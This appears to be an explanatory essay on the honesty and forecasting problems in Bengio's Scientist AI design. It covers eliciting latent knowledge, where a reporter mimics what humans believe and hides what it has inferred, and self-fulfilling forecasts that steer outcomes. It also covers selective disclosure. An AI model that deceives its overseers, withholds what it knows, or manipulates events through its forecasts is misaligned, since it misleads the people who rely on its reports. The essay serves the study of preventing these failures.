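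If people judge all 1,000 training scenes correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the score can't distinguish them. Suppose 1,000 new scenes all appear to show a diamond, but in ten of them it has been stolen in a way no viewer could notice. If the predictor has inferred the thefts, the direct translator gets every scene right. The human simulator says "yes", the diamond is there, every time and is wrong about the ten thefts. If it gave each "yes" a probability of 99%, it would still be perfectly calibrated on these scenes.

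Errors in the training answers make the problem worse. If a training scene misleads the people who label it, the human simulator reproduces their mistake, and training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

### Better labels and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a situation where it fails. They reject a method if they find one plausible failure, because they want something that works however capable the AI becomes. A method that fails this test might still work in practice.

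One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing, and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the scene correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observers loses points for answering that the diamond is safe.

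The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator. It would fail only when the AI exploited something outside human understanding, such as an unknown property of transistors. Better labels make the human simulator more accurate, but they don't guarantee that training will produce the direct translator.

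A second proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator needs only a translation between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The penalty is meant to favour the direct translator, but the length of the translation depends on the predictor. If a large predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a long translation. If the human model takes a million units to describe, the penalty would favour the direct translator when the translation takes 100,000 units, but the human simulator when it takes 10 million. The penalty could therefore start to favour the human simulator as the predictor grows.

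Later proposals looked for signs that a reporter's workings could help predict human judgements, as a human simulator's should. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to these too, in which a human simulator is so scrambled that its workings would not help predict human judgements. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

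### Naming the hidden facts

In the vault, the predictor's internal variables have no labels, so nobody knows which of them represent the diamond. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed that Scientist AI use sentences as its latent variables instead. "The diamond is in the vault" would then be the name of a variable, and the predictor would have to give it a probability. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that this bypasses the ELK problem "to some extent".

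The contextualized data distinguish "a guard said that the diamond is in the vault" from "the diamond is in the vault". Bengio calls the second form factual syntax, and someone who wants to know whether the diamond is there uses that form to ask. The predictor may never have seen that exact sentence, but Bengio expects it to interpret new sentences using the words and grammar it has learned, as existing language models do.

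The predictor could still read the factual form as "people believe that the diamond is in the vault", but its data would contain a great deal of evidence against that reading. For example, if a museum lists a painting as a seventeenth-century original and a laboratory later finds a pigment in it that chemists first made in the twentieth century, the finding changes what experts believe about the painting but not the painting's age. A predictor that confused the two would struggle to explain the laboratory's result. History contains many cases in which people were fooled and later found out, whereas the vault's original training scenes contained none.

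These cases serve the same purpose as the operator's labels, on a much larger scale, and have a similar weakness. The predictor might take the factual form to mean "well-informed people would eventually conclude this", which fits every forgery that anyone has exposed. That meaning differs from "this is true" only for forgeries that nobody would ever expose. For most questions this would be a minor fault, because the answer would match the best human judgement. It would matter most for questions where the predictor had inferred more than people could, which are also the questions where a very capable predictor would be most useful.

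### A guarantee for confident answers

Bengio argues for a one-sided guarantee, under which the predictor may withhold what it has inferred but is not confidently wrong. To explain this, he treats the predictor as a classifier with three outputs. A probability close enough to 100% counts as "true", one close enough to 0% counts as "false", and anything in between counts as "unknown".

The argument starts from the training data, which contain only statements known to be true or false. Some are direct observations, and others can be deduced from the data by methods available to people and their computers. A very capable predictor might discover better methods. It could then answer "true" or "false" whenever it can settle a question, or only when people could have settled it too. Both behaviors fit the training data. In the second case, the predictor would answer "unknown" to some questions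 it could have settled, which withholds information without asserting anything false. Bengio argues that confident falsehoods, by contrast, should become rarer as data and computing power increase.

Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio rephrases them. Nobody knows today whether a drug will injure a particular patient. But the statement "the posterior probability of injury is between 90% and 95%" is already true or false, because the data and the prior determine the posterior. The formal paper by Bengio and colleagues adds a safety margin for the predictor's own error. If Q is the predictor's answer, P is the posterior and the two differ by at most δ, then:

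l + δ < Q < h − δ implies l < P < h

If the error is at most 2 percentage points, for example, an estimated risk below 3% means that the posterior risk is below 5%.

The paper's definition of a confident error has an adjustable margin. If a predictor avoids such errors at every margin, the posterior chance that a claim is false is at most twice what the predictor's answer implies. For claims to which the predictor gives at least 50%, this leaves the following ranges:

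| Predictor's answer | Posterior probabilities the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 98% | 96% to 100% |
| 90% | 80% to 100% |
| 70% | 40% to 100% |
| 50% | 0% to 100% |

An answer of 98% is therefore informative, but an answer of 50% is compatible with anything. A patient who reads that there is a 50% chance that a drug is safe in pregnancy may think the evidence is evenly balanced even if it points strongly to harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor might have made deductions that do not show up in its answers, and they say this would not violate their condition.

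### Unlimited data and computation

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. With finite data and computing power, the system can still be overconfident on rare questions, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a well-established scientific theory failing when experiments test it under new conditions. If one question in 100,000 got a confident false answer, a system that handled a million questions a day would give ten such answers, and its users would have no easy way to spot them.

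A human simulator that confidently reported a fake diamond as real would violate the assumption that the predictor converges on the posterior. Ruling out such a simulator is the hard part of ELK, because people cannot check the answers where it differs from the direct translator.

The training score is supposed to reach those answers indirectly, by penalizing inconsistent probabilities. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea, comparing a reporter's answers across many scenes. If tampering were obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, a human simulator would report only the obvious case, which would look suspicious. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent on every check people can apply. But they called this counterexample far from watertight, and thought some consistency check might make honest answers much easier to compute than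 a consistent false story. Bengio's approach therefore resembles one of the more promising ideas in the ELK report, although nobody has shown that it works.

The first versions of Scientist AI would not have the guarantee. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the mathematics requires training a system from scratch, which is expensive. LawZero could start by adapting an existing language model, but would have to rely on experiments to show that the model had become more honest.

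### When the meaning of a statement drifts

After the 2025 talk, an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest. Bengio replied that the meaning of a latent statement might drift into something else. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out.

The 2026 paper relies mainly on the preference for compact explanations to guard against private meanings. A private meaning would take extra description, and it should also conflict with some statements and measurements related to the original meaning. This preference is a version of the complexity penalty from the ELK report, so it raises the same question of whether the truthful meaning is always the simpler one. Scientist AI has an advantage because its variables are sentences from the start and may need less translation. But the neural network that assigns the probabilities could still work in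 terms that people would not recognise.

Some drift in meaning would be hard to notice. In hospital data, "the patient recovered" could come to mean "the hospital recorded the patient as recovered". The two usually agree, but a hospital that discharges people too early will record some recoveries that never happened, so the predictor might give a 97% probability of recovery to someone who is still ill. Paraphrases or translations would not reveal the error if "got better" and "was cured" had drifted in the same way, but a blood test a week later might.

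Bengio suggested checking whether latent statements mean the same thing in the predictor as they do in an ordinary language model. This could reveal that a statement has a bizarre meaning in the predictor. It would be less likely to reveal a drift towards what people record or believe, because the ordinary model learned from human text and might have the same fault.

### Knowledge that cannot be put into words

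The guarantee applies only to statements in natural language. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio acknowledged that a neural network could contain other beliefs that stay hidden. Christiano and colleagues also worried about this, and most of all that parts of a model's reasoning might match no human concept. They considered this a messier difference than an AI describing the world as atoms where people think of objects. They pointed out that some computations inside large language models were already hard to recognise.

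The hospital predictor might estimate the chance of kidney failure from a combination of 300 blood measurements that has no name and that the Explainer could not easily state. The Explainer might instead cite the patient's age and blood pressure. Bengio and colleagues reply that the penalty on inconsistent probabilities should catch an explanation that fails to support its conclusion. The penalty might still miss an explanation that leads to roughly the right figure but leaves out the main reason for it. Hidden knowledge of this kind is one reason researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly.

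A predictor may also never compute the fact its users want to know. *Is ELK enough?* (Shimi, Flint and colleagues, 2022) explores cases in which the plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, yet some reasonable predictors would lead to the answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. For example, if a plan replaced the camera's feed with a recording, the predictor could forecast the video from the recording alone, without calculating what happens in the room. Even a perfect direct translator would then have no information about the diamond to translate. Scientist AI would at least have to give the diamond's location a probability if someone asked about it.

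### Whether safety requires solving ELK

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their design still faces the ELK problem. If a capable model's outputs need not reflect what it has inferred, honest-looking outputs provide little assurance. Caution alone does not avoid this problem, because the Guardrail has to distinguish a plan that is safe for reasons people don't understand from one that merely looks safe to them, just as it would have to tell a real diamond from a good fake.

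They reply that safety does not require a full solution to ELK. If the predictions leave doubt about whether an action is harmful, the Guardrail can block it, so withheld knowledge leads to lost opportunities rather than disasters. They also argue that a hidden process inside the network that steers answers towards harm would have to show up in the explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they treat as rare in their safety theorem. They make the same argument about drift, which they consider dangerous only if it is coordinated towards one of the designated harms.

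This reply is good where knowledge is merely withheld and blocking an action is safe, but it is less convincing where the meaning of a statement drifts. If "someone will be injured" came to mean "people will find out that someone was injured", that single change could make the Guardrail miss every concealed injury. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic shift would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and to conflict with related statements. The ELK report gives a reason to doubt this. Unlike an arbitrary pattern of errors, answering with what people would conclude is a fairly simple rule that fits most of the data.

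The Guardrail could account for drift by considering several possible meanings of "harm" and blocking any action predicted to cause harm under at least one reasonably likely meaning. But one meaning might be "something that people would not understand", and a Guardrail that counted it as reasonably likely would also block many harmless plans.

The reply also concerns safety rather than what users end up believing. If a doctor asks about kidney damage and the hospital predictor returns "unknown", the answer is not false and the one-sided guarantee holds. But a doctor who already believes the drug is safe may keep prescribing it even though the blood tests contain evidence that it is not.

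## Predictions that make themselves true

Forecasts about banks, elections and diseases can change the outcome, unlike forecasts of rain, because people read them and act on them. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, the bank's customers may withdraw their savings and cause the failure. A prediction that the bank will survive might also come true if the newspaper published it instead, so accuracy alone does not determine which forecast to publish.

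### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are about. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that appear after its own release, so that retraining it on those data would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is measured on the data that appear after its own release. It can achieve a low error by predicting outcomes well or by making them easier to predict.

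Some predictions prevent what they predict. A student who hears that they are likely to fail may study harder and pass. A teacher who gives many such warnings may get a reputation for raising false alarms, as Levmore (2026) points out in *Capital Markets and Oracles*. Levmore adds that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to fulfil or defeat itself, which makes it hard to tell who is good at predicting.

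### A bank with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Here is a version with different numbers. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes:

f(p) = 0.02 + 0.96(3p² − 2p³)

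Even a completely reassuring forecast leaves a 2% chance of a run, and more alarming forecasts make a run more likely.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 98% | 98% |

Forecasts of about 2%, 50% and 98% are self-consistent, or what mathematicians call fixed points, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. If the newspaper announced 2% for a thousand such banks, about 20 would suffer runs, compared with about 980 if it announced 98%. It would be well calibrated in both cases, although its choice would have determined whether most of the banks suffered runs.

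The newspaper's record would not reveal this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes while making forecasts that efficient statistical tests cannot distinguish from the true outcomes. To judge whether a different forecast would have been better, an investigator needs to know what would have happened if it had been given. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) also distinguishes predicting well in hindsight from doing better than other forecasts would have done if they had been given.

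### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule grades a forecast against what happened. It is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The usual theory assumes that forecasters cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956.

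If a forecaster announces p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is larger when the outcome is harder to predict, and the second is the forecaster's error. A forecaster who cannot affect q can improve the score only by reducing the error. The newspaper can also improve its score by making a run very likely or very unlikely.

The 50% forecast is self-consistent, but its expected score of 0.25 is the worst of any announcement the newspaper could make. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes similar cases, in which methods that look for stable models end up with the worst-scoring one. The 2% and 98% forecasts both score about 0.02. The Brier score therefore gives the newspaper a strong reason to avoid 50% but no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

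A slightly wrong forecast gets the best possible score. If the newspaper announces a 0.5% chance of a run, the true chance is about 2%. Understating the risk adds a little error, but it also calms depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict. An announcement of 99.5% scores equally well because overstating the risk alarms depositors, which also makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. Suppose announcing a 30% chance of an event makes its true probability 30%, and each 10-point change in the announcement moves the true probability by 2 points in the same direction. Under the Brier score, the announcement with the best expected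 score is about 23%, which makes the true probability about 29%.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, choosing the forecast's influence at random. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as if two of the five probabilities were each off by 7 percentage points. These were toy models, so the result is only weak evidence about the size of errors in real forecasting.

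If an event has only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired. But a very strict rule of this kind rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict poorly where the reward is small. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a two-outcome model with audits.

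Another approach is to treat the outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast towards them. Suppose the newspaper starts by announcing 40%, sees that runs follow 36% of the time, and announces 36% for the next group of banks. If it continues this way, its forecasts fall to 30%, 23%, 15%, 8%, 4% and finally 2%. If it starts at 60%, they rise to 98%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, procedures like this lead to self-consistent forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for preferring one over another. The starting forecast determines which one the procedure reaches, so a bank's survival could depend on an arbitrary setting.

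### How steering might arise without intent

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, characters disagree about whether a machine that can predict almost anything will manipulate the world. An intern worries that it will have to choose between several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician points out that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what happened and does not reward them for their effects. The predictions might keep cycling and never settle. An economist compares the strategies inside the machine to traders in a prediction market. A strategy that helped cause an event the others did not expect would look more accurate than them, and training might give it more influence.

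Demski was unsure which of the characters was right, and the answer depends on how the machine learns. If it trains only on a fixed set of past data, its outputs cannot change those data, so training would not favor a strategy of causing surprises. If its developers keep retraining it on the results of its own predictions, or choose between versions by their accuracy after release, they could end up favoring strategies that influence events. The consequence-invariance requirement for Scientist AI is meant to prevent this.

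A predictor that advises another AI system could have the same problem. *Predictors as Agents* describes how it could steer both systems towards situations that are easy to predict, even if those situations are worse by the standards of the system it advises. The predictor may not need to understand its own role to do this. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a predictor with only a vague model of itself could still make self-fulfilling predictions if it came to believe that extremely accurate predictors exist.

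### Accurate prognoses that harm patients

Doctors, for example, use predictions to decide whom to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model learns from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

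Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and that the model's predictions match the old records:

| Tumour growth | Predicted six-month survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths, yet the model seems to have improved on a common measure of discrimination, which is its ability to give higher predictions to patients who survive than to those who die. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, it rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap between the groups has widened.

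van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting. There is one treatment and one yes-or-no feature of the patients, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If they treated everyone, the treatment helps both groups, and the new policy withdraws it from patients with a poor prognosis, then the model harms those patients and its discrimination does not fall. The authors' numerical experiments suggest that the problem does not require unusually strong treatment effects. They used simulated data, however, so they do not show how often it happens in hospitals.

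Checking calibration would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But calibration can also get worse when a model helps patients. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them will have heart attacks than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after release must have changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

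Retraining could hide the harm, because a new version of the cancer model would learn that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, and its predictions would be calibrated as long as doctors continued to withhold radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If hospitals refuse it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, they may not notice when better technology would help those patients.

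A prediction can also prevent doctors from learning even when it does not change the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts this as self-fulfilling too, since the prediction changed how the death came about. Nobody has tested whether treatment was futile, though the death seems to confirm it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would reduce the problem but leave the model with less to learn from.

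The cancer model's 40% was an accurate estimate of survival under the old policy. A doctor who took it as the chance of survival without radiotherapy would be mistaken. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen with and without each treatment. To test whether a model helps, they recommend giving it to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

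### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence its readers. They make the worst-case assumption that the oracle is a highly intelligent agent that would manipulate people to increase its reward. Occasionally, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is why they call it a counterfactual oracle.

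One experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A prediction had no effect if nobody saw it, but if people did, the company made 70% of the profit it would have made without a forecast, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for the predictions nobody saw but not for the published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network was trained to predict 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true when published, was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

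Investors who took the 6 as a forecast of actual profits would be misled, although the oracle had no reason to mislead them. The answer is more useful as a warning. For example, a city that asks about floods wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so that it can act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that predictions of risks should defeat themselves by prompting people to prevent the harm.

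The design also works only for questions that someone can check even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. If a doctor asks whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even if nobody sees the answer. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

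### Competing forecasters

Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, has proposed making forecasters compete. Suppose a regulator asks two forecasters for the chance of a run if it lends the bank money and if it does not. The regulator decides, waits for the outcome and pays each forecaster according to how much better its prediction scored than the other's. A single forecaster might exaggerate one of the risks to push the regulator towards the more predictable option. With two forecasters, choosing that option improves both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the regulator towards it, and one that distorted its answers would expect to lose to an honest rival.

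This works best when the forecasts affect the world only through the regulator's decision. If depositors read them, they might start a run whatever the regulator does, and the two conditional forecasts would not account for that. Two forecasters trained on the same data might also share a bias, in which case they would tie and comparing their scores would not reveal the bias.

### Choosing between forecasts in audited code

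Scientist AI would handle the problem after training. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of a forecast as an intervention, meaning an action that can change later events but not earlier ones. The predictor must be able to answer questions such as "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper announces 30%?" In the bank example, the answer would be 23%, so 30% is not self-consistent. The paper writes the condition for a self-consistent forecast q as:

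q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here Q is the predictor's answer, y is the event, x is the context, and "do" marks an action.

Separate code then selects which forecast to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit. It could select the 2% forecast because the predictor's estimate of harm is lowest for that one. A rule based only on consistency could not select among 2%, 50% and 98%, since all three are consistent. The paper allows several kinds of criteria, including calibration on past data and the predictor's own estimates of harm, but does not rank them.

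Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the announced chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, which cuts the true chance to 10%. Otherwise they use the road, which raises the chance to 90%. The design allows the code to release the forecast that comes closest to being consistent, which here is 50% and is wrong by 40 percentage points. It would be more informative to tell drivers that the chance is 10% if they avoid the road and 90% if they use it.

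The system can also withhold a forecast, but doing so could influence people too. If a newspaper published a reassuring forecast about a bank every week and then stopped, depositors might suspect that the bank was about to fail.

### A forecaster that moves a number

A predictor could steer events without ever giving an inaccurate forecast. This can happen in an example that Bengio and colleagues use to illustrate consequence-invariance, in which a number moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance that the number will go up. If the announced chance is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is correct.

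A predictor could use this freedom to steer the number towards +5. It would announce a 75% chance of going up whenever the number was below +5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above +5. The number would drift to +5 and stay close to it, and each forecast would be perfectly accurate.

The swap that rules this out is a mirror image, in which positive and negative numbers change places and so do up and down. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy:

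Q(up at z) = 1 − Q(up at −z)

If a consequence-invariant predictor announces 75% at 3, it has to announce 25% at −3. A predictor that steers towards +5 would announce 75% at both, which breaks this rule. In a variation on the example, the number moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position on the circle is special, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

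The paper states two limits on this protection. A target that is its own mirror image, such as zero, is not protected. For other targets, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, which the paper does not analyse.

Both limits apply to the bank example. A bank run and an ordinary week have different causes and consequences, and we know from past data that runs are rare, so it would be hard to find a symmetry that exchanges them. Without one, this mathematical requirement would not rule out a predictor that favoured the 98% forecast. Protection would have to come from the simpler rule against rewarding a prediction's consequences in training, and from the code that chooses what to release.

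### Who is responsible for the choice

People have to write the criteria that the code uses to choose between forecasts, and decide which harms the Guardrail looks for. This makes the people who design and run the system responsible, and they cannot defend a harmful forecast just by saying that it was accurate.

Almost everyone would choose the 2% forecast for the bank. Other choices would be more controversial. If forecasts of rising and falling house prices were both self-consistent, the first would benefit homeowners and the second would benefit prospective buyers. A rule to minimise harm would settle the choice only after someone decided whose losses counted for more. The buyers and owners might never learn there had been a choice, because the published forecast would come true.

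An auditor therefore needs the system to record not only its forecasts and their outcomes but also the other self-consistent forecasts it found, its estimate of what each would cause and the rule it used to choose between them. The system could also give readers some of this information. "The chance of a run is 2% if depositors trust this forecast, and could be 98% if they panic" would describe the bank more accurately than "2%". But it might also frighten some readers into withdrawing their money, so the people running the system would need to predict the effects of that statement too.

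## Why small or selective distortions are hard to detect

A newspaper that publishes only one of several accurate forecasts tells its readers something true but leaves out other forecasts that might have changed what they did. Any answer shorter than the evidence behind it involves a similar choice. Readers can check the statements in an answer much more easily than they can check what it leaves out.

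### A judge who reasons correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result honestly.

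With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 convictions |
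| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 acquittals |

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, so the judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

The prosecutor can't do better than this, because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the starting probability. Here, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. If the judge convicted only when the chance of guilt reached a threshold t, the share of convictions could be at most 0.3/t. A judge who required 90% would convict no more than a third of defendants, so this kind of persuasion succeeds less often when readers require more certainty.

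The investigation doesn't improve the judge's decisions. The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if they had acquitted everyone. But the judge's probabilities are perfectly calibrated: half of the defendants given a 50% chance of guilt are guilty, and none of those given 0% are. An auditor who compared these probabilities with the truth would therefore miss the problem, which is that the prosecutor chose not to gather some of the evidence.

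This result depends on the prosecutor being bound to a particular investigation and having to report its findings honestly. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that if the prosecutor could say anything, the judge would ignore the prosecutor and always acquit.

The arithmetic does not depend on the prosecutor's motive. If a laboratory had always used a cheap test that incriminated all guilty people and three in seven innocent ones, it would lead to the same 60 convictions, even though nobody chose the test for that purpose. After an incriminating result, a judge who knew the test's error rates would still put the probability of guilt at 50%, while one who thought the test was perfect would put it at 100%, which is 50 percentage points too high.

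### Four true sentences about twenty trials

An AI system without goals could still mislead people by reporting only some of the true findings. Suppose researchers have run 20 equally good trials of a blood-pressure drug, and only eight found a benefit. A user asks whether the drug works, and the answer describes only four of those eight. Every sentence in the answer is true, so a fact-checker who looked up the four trials would find nothing to correct.

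If the system had drawn the four trials at random, the chance that all of them were positive would be:

(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) × (5/17) ≈ 0.014

A random draw would therefore look like this only about 1.4% of the time. On average, it would include 1.6 positive trials.

The effect on a reader depends on what they assume about the selection. Suppose the reader initially gives the drug a 50% chance of working, and each trial finds a benefit 60% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it does not. Each positive trial then doubles the odds that the drug works, and each negative one multiplies them by 4/7.

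| What the reader knows | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| The results of all 20 trials | 24% |
| Four positive results, which the reader takes for a random sample | 94% |
| Four positive results, which the reader knows the system picked from 20 because they were positive | 53% |

The trusting reader's estimate is off by 70 percentage points. The reader who knows about the selection learns only that at least four of the 20 trials found a benefit, which was likely whether or not the drug works. That reader avoids the large error but still cannot reach 24%, because the answer omits the results of the other 16 trials.

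Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a similar problem in which a salesman has many facts about a product and a buyer can take in only a few of them. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour), the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact reported.

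### What does the selecting when nothing has a goal

Milgrom's salesman picks favourable facts because he earns a commission. In a system without goals, several other things could produce the same selection.

Short answers have to leave things out, but brevity alone does not make them consistently favour one side. If a system picked four trials of a drug at random for every answer, some answers would make the drug look too good and others would make it look too bad. The answers would consistently favour the drug only if something made the system more likely to pick positive trials.

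Uneven coverage could cause this. Suppose people write five times as much about each positive trial as about each negative one, and the system picks trials in proportion to how often they appear in its data. The chance that all four trials it picks are positive then rises from 1.4% to about 28%. Its selection would accurately reflect how much people discuss each trial, but the user didn't ask about that.

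The wording of a question can also affect which evidence the answer includes. A system might respond to "Why does this drug lower blood pressure?" with reasons to think that it does, and to "What are the doubts about this drug?" with the 12 trials that found no benefit. Two people could each ask the same system one of these questions, get a good answer, and come away with opposite beliefs. The system should ideally correct the assumption in the first question, but a predictor trained on human text may not do so if many writers in that text answered the question as asked.

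Past readers can also influence what a system selects. If developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people prefer a clear conclusion to a mixed one, training will tend to favor answers that leave out the failed trials. Bengio and colleagues object to this kind of training because it rewards answers for their effects on the people who evaluate them. Consequence-invariance would keep such ratings out of the Scientist AI predictor. Raters' preferences could still affect what users read if a company used an ordinary chatbot to turn the predictor's output into readable prose, since such ratings would have shaped the chatbot.

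The Explainer has to select because the predictor cannot average over every statement that might bear on a question. In theory, the choice of statements makes no difference to the final probability. For any statement z:

P(works) = P(z) × P(works | z) + P(not z) × P(works | not z)

A predictor with perfectly consistent probabilities would therefore estimate 24% whichever trials the Explainer proposed, because its data include all 20. But a real predictor might give the statements in its input more weight than everything else it had learned, in which case four positive trials could raise its estimate.

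Even if the number was right, the explanation could mislead. The system can return the Explainer's statements along with its answer, so a user might see "24%" followed by four true statements about successful trials. All four are consistent with the number, so a penalty on inconsistent probabilities would not catch the omission. A user who found the statements more convincing than the number could end up with an estimate close to the trusting reader's 94%.

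### When sceptical readers can force full disclosure

Readers can sometimes defeat selective disclosure by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller cannot lie about the number of apples but can be vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to state the exact number.

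Milgrom proved a similar result for his salesman when the buyer can take in all the facts. Since the salesman could always reveal everything, he will never choose a report that makes the buyer value the product below what the full facts would justify. But a buyer who reasons correctly cannot overvalue products on average. With no undervalued products to offset overvalued ones, the buyer must value every product correctly, so the salesman hides nothing that would change the buyer's valuation.

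In the drug example, a sceptical reader who knew there were 20 trials would treat the 16 missing ones as failures and put the chance that the drug works at about 0.2%. Someone who wanted to promote the drug would then have to mention the other four positive trials. The reader would count eight successes, assume the other 12 trials failed, and arrive at the correct figure of 24%.

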